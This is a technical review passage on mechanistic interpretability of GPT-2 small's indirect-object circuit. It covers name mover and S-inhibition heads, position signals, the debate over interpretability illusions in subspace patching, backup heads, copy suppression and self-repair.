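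In another experiment, they changed the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention. They replaced the outputs on the original prompts with those from prompts in which the two people had exchanged roles. The name movers then attended to S1 and copied the subject's name. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

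This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the heads' attention rather than just observing how it varied. The names in the prompt stayed the same, and when the heads' attention moved from one name to the other, the output did too. The reversal may come partly from the backup and negative heads, though, since the inserted signal reaches them as well as the three name movers.

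### How many heads can copy names

Wang and colleagues calculated copy scores to check heads they had already found. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, started from the weights instead and looked for every head that performs a given operation. Their method, MAPS, represents a head as a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary:

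M = E W_OV U

(Vectors are rows, following their convention.) E contains the token embeddings after they pass through the model's first MLP, and U is the unembedding matrix. Each entry gives how much the head would raise the score of the column's token by attending to the row's token. In a head that copies names, the largest entry in the row for "Mary" is in the column for "Mary".

The test for name copying used 132 names from GPT-2's vocabulary. A name passed only if it was the single highest-scoring token, a stricter criterion than being in the top five. The required pass rate was more lenient, and a head counted as a name copier if at least 15% of the names passed. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, only 5 of 1,200 random matrices with realistic statistics met this threshold for any of the operations studied, compared with 250 trained heads.

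In GPT-2 small, all three name movers qualified as name copiers, and both negative heads qualified as name suppressors. Another 21 heads also qualified as copiers, including six of the eight backup name movers. By this criterion, a sixth of the model's heads can copy names, though only the three name movers dominate the task.

Elhelo and Geva tested whether the 15 copiers that Wang and colleagues had not classified do copy names when the model runs. They gave the model the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, and restricted each head's attention to the name. The share of names that a head promoted correlated at 0.94 with the share predicted from its weights. This test uses the vectors that reach each head, so at least for these heads, the shortcut of starting from an early layer gives similar results.

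A head's weights show what it would write if it attended to a name, but the prompt determines whether it attends to one. Head 8.11 copies 88% of names according to its weights. With unrestricted attention, it promoted the right name only 23% of the time on the document prompt, but 92% of the time on a prompt that listed names, each followed by an arrow and the same name again. Many heads have name-copying weights. The name movers stand out on this task because they also attend strongly to the right name at END.

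Elhelo and Geva also removed the copying heads, though in GPT-2 XL rather than GPT-2 small. On the prompts with names and arrows, GPT-2 XL was right 76% of the time. Setting the outputs of 133 name-copying heads to zero at the last position reduced this to 0%, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads reduced it to 65% on average. So heads identified only by their OV matrices can be essential to a model's ability to copy names.

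### Tokens other than names

Wang and colleagues found early evidence that the label "name mover", which describes what these heads do on one task, is too narrow. They gave GPT-2 small sequences of 100 random tokens, repeated once. Most of the name movers, backup name movers and negative heads wrote along the direction of the correct next token, with the negative heads lowering its logit. The tokens were drawn from the whole vocabulary, so these heads can copy without names or grammar.

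In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) found that head 9.9 also helps GPT-2 small complete acronyms, such as when it continues "The Chief Executive Officer (" with the letters of "CEO". They built 800 phrases from random nouns, so that the model could not rely on memorised acronyms, and used activation patching to find which heads were responsible. Four heads (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4) mattered for all three letters. The researchers called these letter mover heads because each attends to the capital letter at the start of the relevant word and appears to copy it into the acronym.

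This copying differs slightly from the operation that the copy score tests. GPT-2 has separate tokens for a capital letter with and without a space before it. The heads read the token with the space and promote the one without it, so a test that counted only identical tokens would not detect this copying.

The evidence from the weights is also less clear for letters than for names. In the matrix for head 8.11, García-Carrasco and colleagues found only a slight tendency for each letter to promote itself. The pattern became obvious when they added the matrices of all four heads. They also repeated the plot of attention against output for 8.11, and its output in the direction of the correct letter rose with its attention to that letter. The evidence that 9.9 copies letters comes from the patching, its attention and the combined matrix.

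Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found similar mover heads in GPT-2 medium, the next model up in size, that promote whatever token they attend to. They compared the names task with one about coloured objects and found that the heads that copied names overlapped considerably with those that copied colours. They concluded that part of the circuit is a general procedure for copying from a list of options.

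### Copying in ordinary text

All of these tests use artificial prompts. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at what GPT-2 small's attention layers do on ordinary text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's heads, before the output matrix W_O, so that every learned feature is a direction with a separate section for each of the 12 heads. The share of feature i that belongs to head k is then

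share(i, k) = ‖d_i,k‖ / Σⱼ ‖d_i,j‖

where d_i,k is head k's section of the feature's direction.

In the later layers, Kissane and colleagues found features that greatly raise the logit of a particular name and activate because that name appeared earlier in the text. Heads 9.9 and 9.6 contributed most to these features. Such features were fairly common among the 30 they picked at random for inspection, which suggests that name moving may account for a surprisingly large part of what the late attention layers do.

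This supports the original account for 9.6 and 9.9, on text that nobody designed to elicit copying. Kissane and colleagues do not mention 10.0 as copying, so the evidence that it does depends more on its weights and on artificial prompts. Their autoencoders also reproduce the late layers poorly on the indirect object task, possibly because features for individual names are too rare to learn well. This makes them of little use for analyzing what the name movers write on the original prompts.

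Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the model's 144 heads perform at least two different tasks. They inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. Head 10.2, a backup name mover, both copies digits from earlier in a text and completes web addresses. Removing it increased the model's error on each of these tasks more than removing any other head in layer 10 did. Elhelo and Geva examined the weights of the three name movers and found that each head implements many other relations between tokens besides copying names.

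McDougall and colleagues measured how much of head 10.7's behavior a single operation explains. They first ran the sign-reversed test on the entire vocabulary instead of only on names. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most when attending to it. This prediction from the weights held up fairly well on web text. In 78.2% of cases where the head attended strongly to an earlier token, that token was among the ten that the head's direct effect suppressed most.

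They then deleted everything the head writes except its suppression of the tokens it attends to. The remaining output accounted for 81.1% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence relative to removing that effect entirely. To run the same test on 9.9, one would keep only the part of its output that raises the token it attends to, and measure how much of its effect on ordinary text remains. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kissane and colleagues ran this test on the name movers, so their results don't show how much of what these heads do outside the task is copying.

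## Why do the heads attend to the indirect object and not the subject?

The name movers can copy either name in the prompt, so their output depends on which one they attend to. According to Wang and colleagues, heads in layers 0 to 6 detect at S2 that "John" has occurred before. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry this information to END, where it changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John".

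### The search for what directs the name movers

Heads read only from earlier positions, so the name movers' keys at "Mary" and the first "John" cannot carry information about which name is repeated later. The query at END can, because END comes after the repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries.

"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching again, with the name movers' queries as the receiver instead of the final residual stream. Patching any one of the four S-inhibition heads caused a significant drop in the logit difference. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first mention of the subject (S1) and less to the indirect object (IO).

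Wang and colleagues plot the size of this shift but don't list the values. Zhang and Nanda's noise experiment gives a rough idea of it. When they disrupted S2, the name movers attended almost equally to IO and S1.

The term "S-inhibition" implies that these heads push attention away from the subject rather than pull it towards the indirect object. Attention weights add up to one, so a shift from the subject to the indirect object fits both descriptions. But the S-inhibition heads read mainly from S2, the second mention of the subject's name, which makes the first description more likely.

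### From the repeated name to END

On average, the four S-inhibition heads give S2 0.51 of their attention from END. Their output depends on the position of S1, but they do not attend to S1 directly, so earlier heads must already have moved that information to S2. Wang and colleagues traced this information by patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values. Four earlier heads had a significant effect, and they detect the repeated name in two different ways.

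Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". This works because previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 write information about the first "John" at the position of "went".

Induction heads usually help a model continue repeated text, which here would mean predicting "went" after the second "John". In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to S1, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

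Three more heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) act through the S-inhibition heads' keys, probably by strengthening the position information at S2. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also affect these keys, but in doing so they lower the logit difference. No head had a significant effect on the S-inhibition heads' queries, so the experiments do not explain why those heads attend to a repeated name.

The evidence for this part of the circuit is weaker than for the name movers. The duplicate token heads attend strongly to earlier occurrences even in sequences of random tokens, so their attention does not depend on names or grammar. However, Wang and colleagues did not have time to check from the weights whether these heads match identical tokens and copy position information. They also left out a similar check on the induction heads.

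### Which name is repeated, and where it first occurred

The S-inhibition heads write two signals about the subject. The token signal identifies the repeated name and makes the name movers attend less to that name wherever it occurs. The position signal identifies where the repeated name first occurred and makes the name movers attend less to that position, whatever name is there.

Both signals favour "Mary" on an ordinary prompt. The experiment that made the name movers copy "John" exchanged the two people's roles, which reversed both signals. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues also replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from other altered prompts. The table shows the six conditions for the Mary and John example.

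| Names in the altered prompt, in order | Token signal | Position signal | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (unaltered) | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Reversed | Original | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | Original | Reversed | −0.99 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | Unrelated | Reversed | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

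Reversing the position signal alone was enough to make the model prefer "John". Reversing the token signal alone only halved its preference for "Mary". Wang and colleagues summarise the results as a sum of two effects:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 s_pos + 0.99 s_tok

where s_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and s_tok is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed token signal. The mean error is 7% of the normal logit difference. The errors all go the same way, though: the measured value is higher than the formula's in every condition, by 0.28 on average. This suggests a small preference for the indirect object that does not depend on what the S-inhibition heads write.

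The position and token signals have different origins. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with a changed position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The earlier heads therefore supply the position signal but hardly any of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads could get the token signal from S2, since the token there is "John".

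Other researchers have since turned this account into a test for interpretability methods. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark, treats the two signals as variables in a causal model that predicts the logit difference. It measures how closely the effects of interventions on the S-inhibition heads match the causal model's predictions.

### The word "and"

Wang and colleagues ruled out absolute position as the signal by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from prompts with longer openings, which moved every name further along. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They expected the signal to depend mostly on the distance between S1 and S2. A longer opening preserves that distance, but it also preserves many other relations, including the order of the names and the words between them, so this test doesn't show which of them the signal depends on.

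Kissane and colleagues used their sparse autoencoders to look for a more exact answer. They found that the signal depends on whether the repeated name first occurred before or after the word "and". The original templates could not reveal this because all 15 join the two names with "and", so the first name always comes before it.

To test the idea, they replaced the attention output at S2, in the layers that contain the induction heads, with output from altered prompts. When they changed several features of the prompts at once but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of its logit difference. Changing only "and" to "alongside" lowered its performance even though the distance between S1 and S2 stayed the same, so distance cannot be the whole explanation.

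### A few directions in the residual stream

A signal that distinguishes two places could take up very little of a 768-number vector. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for it in the model's weights. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a head's OV matrix into 64 simpler parts:

W_OV = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Component i measures how far the incoming vector points along vᵢ, multiplies that by sᵢ, and writes the result along the direction uᵢ. The label 8.10.1 means component 1 of head 8.10, with components also numbered from zero.

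They then measured how strongly each component's output feeds into the matrix that determines a later head's attention. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for this purpose. It multiplies the two matrices and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the originals:

score(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

The score was mostly noise for whole heads, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. But a few single components stood out clearly. Component 8.6.2 fed into name mover 9.9 much more strongly than the other components of head 8.6 did, with a score five standard deviations above the average. Each S-inhibition head had one such dominant component.

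To check that these components matter when the model runs, Merullo and colleagues measured how much more head 9.9 attends to IO than to S1. The average difference was about 0.7. Deleting a single dominant component usually reduced it by 7% to 14%, although deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect. Keeping only the dominant component in each of the four heads left a difference of about 0.3, less than half of the original. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value in each head left just 0.04, so this name mover does not read what those heads write most strongly.

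Another experiment replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of one component's output direction. On 200 prompts, half in each name order, moving one way along the direction of 8.10.1 made 9.9 attend less to the first name, and moving the other way made it attend less to the second. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about the names in the prompt, so this direction encodes only position. Neither random heads nor other components had the same effect.

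The signal seems to be part of a more general system for keeping track of items in a list. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and had it predict the missing one. Adjusting three S-inhibition components together could direct head 9.9's attention to different places in the list. Setting them to match the position of the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. Whether an item comes before or after "and" can distinguish only two places, so the model must use some additional cue for longer lists.

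Heads outside the published circuit also affect the name movers' queries. Of the newly found ones, head 8.3 had the strongest link to 9.9's attention. It attends to words that would make sense as a continuation, such as "pork" after "I am eating" but not after "I am drinking". It may help direct 9.9 towards relevant words in general, but it does little to favour one name over the other. Deleting its main component reduced the difference in attention between the two names by less than 0.01.

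### Can a patch work through an inactive path?

Experiments like these change a vector along only a few directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a path the model does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it returns x. The first value doesn't affect the output, and the second would, but it is always 0. Suppose the input is 1 and we want the network to act as if it were 5. Replacing the third value with 5 gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. We can instead patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, replacing the component in that direction with its value for input 5. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The second patch uses variation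 in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second value, while the third value, which normally carries the input to the output, stays at 1.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, at END in layer 8. They swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, so the swap should reverse the position signal. They found one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream using distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction along which swapping activations best changes the model's answer. They calculated a third direction, without training, as the change to the residual stream that would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other.

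The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference, as a percentage of its original value, and how often the model then predicted the subject's name. A decrease of 100% removes the preference for "Mary", and 200% fully reverses it.

| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Subject predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
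| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Direction calculated from the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Swapping the whole residual stream causes a decrease of less than 200% because both prompts have the same subject, so the token signal still favours "Mary". Wang and colleagues' figures for this case agree well, with a change from 3.55 to −0.99, or a decrease of 128%.

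The MLP direction behaves like the misleading patch in the small network. At least three-quarters of the dimensions of the MLP's hidden activations don't affect its output. Taking out the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions removed most of the direction's effect, and swapping all the MLP's activations slightly helped the model give the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch there doesn't necessarily reflect anything the model has learned.

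The trained residual direction passed the same tests. Removing its disconnected part, which the three name movers' queries cannot read, made little difference. The direction was also close to the one calculated from the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads write along the trained direction, so their output matches what the name movers read. This is good evidence for the proposed link between the two groups of heads.

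### The reply, and what it settles

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and show that even the good patch in the small network can fail the test. The output does not change when an amount is added to the third value and half as much is subtracted from the second, so the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part. With that part removed, the patch that should raise the output from 1 to 5 raises it only to 1.8. A large loss of effect therefore does not prove that a direction is misleading. If such cases occur in real models, Wu and colleagues would regard them as evidence of hidden causal structure.

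They also consider the MLP result too weak to need explaining, since the patch changed the prediction only 4.2% of the time. They argue that a percentage decrease in the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model's answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure on the grounds that several components often contribute to one signal. A component that consistently removes half of the preference is then important, because three of them together would reverse it. This is a fair defence for GPT-2 small, where four S-inhibition heads contribute to the same signal and the normal logit difference is about 3.5, far from the near-tie in the reply's example.

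The disagreement may have narrowed since then. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, was also a co-author of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* when it was published at a conference (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of each learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole vector at the same place, which requires no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the rest has an opposite effect. Training methods that reward a larger effect tend to select such parts.

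By this standard, all of the MLP direction's 46.7% is excess, because swapping the whole MLP produces none of the intended effect. The trained residual direction's effect exceeds that of the whole by only 17 percentage points, and the effect of the direction calculated from the name movers' attention does not exceed it. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that their comparison measures only the size of an effect, not whether a direction represents the variable. In the small network, for instance, the misleading patch has exactly the same effect as the whole vector. They leave to interpretation whether an excess is an illusion or hidden structure.

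For this circuit, the dispute is mostly about what to call the MLP result. Wu and colleagues trained their own directions and found the position signal in the same place. Intervening along these directions made the model give the intended answer 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% of the time in the MLP. The dispute doesn't affect Wang and colleagues' evidence for the S-inhibition heads, because they replaced the heads' whole outputs.

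*Talking Heads* is more vulnerable to this objection because its experiments act on single directions. Merullo and colleagues responded by swapping the S-inhibition components between real prompts, which lowered the logit difference by 97.5% and changed the prediction 35% of the time. They had chosen these components by their weights, without training them to maximise the effect. They compare the 97.5% with the −8% for the whole MLP, but the 123.6% for the whole residual stream is a better baseline because the S-inhibition heads write there. The components' effect is nearly four-fifths of that.

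It is less clear how many heads and directions carry the signal. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction on the output of one layer-8 head at a time, no single head could change the model's answer. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 mattered most, but together they changed the answer less than 20% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that all the heads in the layer are crucial. But their measure counts only changed answers, so a head that removed half of the model's preference could still score zero.

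They also found almost no position information at tokens before END, which seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the signal passes through S2. The likely reason is that they searched for a single direction. In experiments described in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), reversing the signal along 13 directions at once at S2 was enough to invert GPT-2 small's answers, while reversing a single direction at both S2 and END inverted them only partly at best.

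## Why does the model still answer correctly when the name movers are removed?

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any heads with the same function. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, even though the three heads have the largest positive direct effects on it. The remaining difference still gives odds of roughly 29 to 1 in favour of the indirect object.

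This is called self-repair. When a component is removed, later components change their output in a way that makes up for the loss. Here, most of the compensation comes from backup name movers, which contribute more to the right answer after the knockout, and negative name movers, which oppose it less. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the knockout on their own prompts and found a somewhat larger drop, from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%.

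The original path patching scan did not reveal this because it held all the other heads at their normal outputs. In a knockout, every later component can change its output in response.

### The eight backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by ablating the name movers and repeating the scan. Heads that had previously helped only slightly now contributed the most to the right answer. Some of these were S-inhibition heads, which already had a role in the circuit. From the others, the researchers kept the eight with an effect above 2%. They describe this choice as arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

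The eight heads do not all behave like name movers. The table shows what each one does in the intact model and which of the three name movers come early enough to affect it.

| Backup head | Attends from END mainly to | Writes | Name movers that can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | IO | In favour of IO | None |
| 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | IO | In favour of IO | 9.6, 9.9 |
| 10.2 | IO and S1 equally | In favour of both names | 9.6, 9.9 |
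| 11.9 | IO and S1 equally | In favour of both names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| 11.2 | S1 | Mostly in favour of S | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| 9.7 | S2 | Against S | None |

The last column follows from the model's architecture, because heads in the same layer read the same residual stream. Removing 9.6 and 9.9 therefore cannot change what 9.0 and 9.7 write. Only the later MLPs and the final normalisation can change how much their output affects the prediction. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 must have been helping before the removal, so the word "backup" suits the other six better. Head 9.7 probably helps by lowering the logit of "John", although one passage in the original paper says that it copies the subject's name.

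*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that five of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10) have a larger effect when other components are not already doing the same job, as one would expect of a backup. However, this interaction does not predict which heads respond to the removal of the name movers. Head 9.0, for example, can show the interaction without responding, because other heads can make its contribution redundant without changing its output.

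*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes a test that removed whole groups of heads, using four sentence frames in both name orders. The backup group looked relatively unimportant while the name movers were working and became important once the name movers were weakened. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers raised the backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68, and that the contribution grew as they removed more of the three name movers.

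To check that this increase matters, they removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, perhaps because other components compensate when the backups cannot. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects added together.

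Gong and colleagues also looked for backups without using the published list. They scored each head u by

growth(u) = effect of removing u after the name movers are gone − effect of removing u while they are present

where the effect is the size of the change in the model's output. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model managed 67%, because a dormant backup looks much like an irrelevant head until something removes the head it backs up. The ranking was not just a reaction to damage, either. When they instead removed sets of three other heads that harmed the model about as much, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing.

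Holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs after the knockout caused a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the published eight. This suggests that the published list leaves out some heads that compensate. However, the method is less reliable elsewhere. Across several groups of heads in GPT-2 small, including induction heads, the ranking correlated only weakly with measured repair (0.12 on average).

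### Copy suppression

The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, which makes little sense if one looks only at this task. McDougall and colleagues explain it as part of a more general behaviour that they call copy suppression. One of their examples is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". It works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, because it has already appeared.
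2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The second step requires the head to find the token that the model is currently predicting. To test this in the weights, McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting only that token. They compared each query with keys made from the first MLP's output for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own.

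GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that only matched similar vectors might also pass the test. As a control, the researchers made the queries from the first MLP's output too, so they represented a token in the text rather than a predicted one. This made the matches worse, which suggests that head 10.7 responds specifically to predictions.

They also examined the head on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, and counted a case as copy suppression if a token met three conditions. It had to be among the model's ten most confident predictions when the head read the residual stream, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. In 80% of the sampled cases, a token met all three.

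### How much of head 10.7 does this explain?

The earlier figure of 81.1% for this head came from restricting its output to suppressing the tokens it attends to. McDougall and colleagues then restricted its input as well. At each position, they kept only what the head read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with an average. They again measured the result by KL divergence.

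Restricting only the reading preserved 95.2% of the head's effect, and restricting both the reading and the writing preserved 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, the figure was 88.1%.

The 76.9% is impressive for a single description of a head on general text. Head 10.7 scored highest, but the same restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. The restricted version of 10.7 accounted for only 45% of the original head's effect when the researchers instead used the absolute change in the model's loss on each token.

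The test also keeps the head's original attention pattern over the tokens that pass the filter. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention scores using only how strongly the model was predicting each token, the share explained fell to 25%. They raised it to 61% by including related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitting a correction for each token. Copy suppression therefore explains what head 10.7 does to a token better than it explains when and how strongly the head acts.

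It is uncertain why a model would learn to do this. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes the model less confident, which fits this guess, but they treat hedging as one of three possible explanations and do not choose between them.

Copy suppression sometimes favors the right answer. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* describes a negative head in GPT-2 medium that helps with the task by making the model less likely to predict the subject's name. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports the same for Pythia, a family of open models. In these models, both names are already strong predictions when the suppression heads read the residual stream, and the heads suppress the one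 that occurs more often in the prompt.

### Why removing the name movers weakens the suppression

On the names task, the negative heads suppress the prediction that the name movers supply. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 write "Mary" at END, and negative head 10.7 reads this in the next layer. If the name movers don't write "Mary", the negative heads should attend less to that name.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from ABC prompts. Afterwards, 10.7's attention to IO was only 0.08 higher than its attention to S1, and 11.10 attended to both almost equally. A head that suppresses both names equally leaves the logit difference unchanged. In the original knockout, 10.7 began to help the correct answer slightly, possibly because "John" occurs twice and the head then suppressed it more than "Mary".

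McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to calculate how a name mover's output for each of 141 names would affect the attention of later heads. Negative heads attend more to a name that a name mover has copied, while backup heads attend less to it. Removing the name movers therefore lets the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy that name.

It is less clear what the later heads respond to in the name movers' output. Most of the backup heads behaved much as before when McDougall and colleagues deleted the simplest candidate, the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" (the token's unembedding vector), from the signal reaching the heads' queries. Even for head 10.7, the rest of the name movers' output mattered slightly more than this direction. The researchers do not know what the rest represents.

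### Adding up the losses and gains

An invented example shows how these responses can hide a large loss. Suppose that the logit difference is 3.5 and the name movers contribute 2.0 of it. Removing them costs 2.0. The backup heads then add 1.2, and the negative heads, which had been subtracting 0.9, now subtract only 0.3, which returns 0.6. The net change is

−2.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 = −0.2

so the logit difference falls to 3.3, a drop of about 6%. Someone who saw only this drop might conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Holding the backups at their original outputs would reveal a loss of 1.4, and holding the negative heads as well would reveal the full 2.0.

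Self-repair in this example comes to 1.8, of which the negative heads supply 0.6, or a third. McDougall and colleagues did the same calculation for the real model. They measured each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the knockout (x) and after it (y), and defined component c's share of the repair as

share(c) = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

The two negative heads accounted for 39%. *Mechanistic Tomography* also points to their importance, since the interaction between the name movers and the negative heads ranked first among those it measured between groups of heads.

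### Layer normalisation and individual neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on general text in several families of models. They removed one head at a time, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, and calculated

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many late heads showed some self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they contributed most. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

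Part of the repair needs no response from any head or MLP. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream tends to make the divisor in the final layer normalisation smaller, which magnifies everything that remains. If S is the original divisor and S′ the new one, the change in the correct token's logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the removed head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda measured the divisor for one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where that head helped most. It shrank on 91% of them when they substituted output from other text, on 99% with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

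Across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The paper elsewhere describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, and warns against treating the number as precise. It measures the effect on a single logit. Normalisation probably matters less for the names task, which is measured by the difference between two names' logits. Both logits are scaled by the same factor, so a 2% increase would add 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effect.

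Rushing and Nanda also found MLP neurons that act somewhat like the negative heads. These neurons partly cancel what an earlier head writes, and they cancel less when that head is removed. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensate on different prompts. For one head in the small Pythia model, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens.

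Compensation can also occur inside a single head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives the example of a head that splits its attention equally between two positions containing the same information. If an experimenter blocks one position, the softmax moves all the attention to the other and the output stays the same. This cannot explain why the model still answers correctly without the name movers, because the knockout replaces those heads' whole output. But it can mislead researchers who test attention to one position at a time.

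Some apparent repair may be a side effect of the experiment. Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation can put a model into a state that no real input would produce and that it was not trained to handle. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats an ablation as a dose whose size depends on the substituted value, and describes measurements of how a direction's total effect changes with the dose. This concern applies less to the name mover result than to many others, because Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and because there is a specific account of how the negative heads respond.

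### Did dropout produce the backups?

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's values to zero at each step. A network trained this way might learn backups for the parts of its computation that dropout removes.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this idea on a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport, and replaced the output of one layer at a time. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and later MLPs suppressed it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

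This shows that self-repair can develop without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but they studied whole layers of a different model on a different task, so dropout could still have made GPT-2 small's backups more numerous or more effective.

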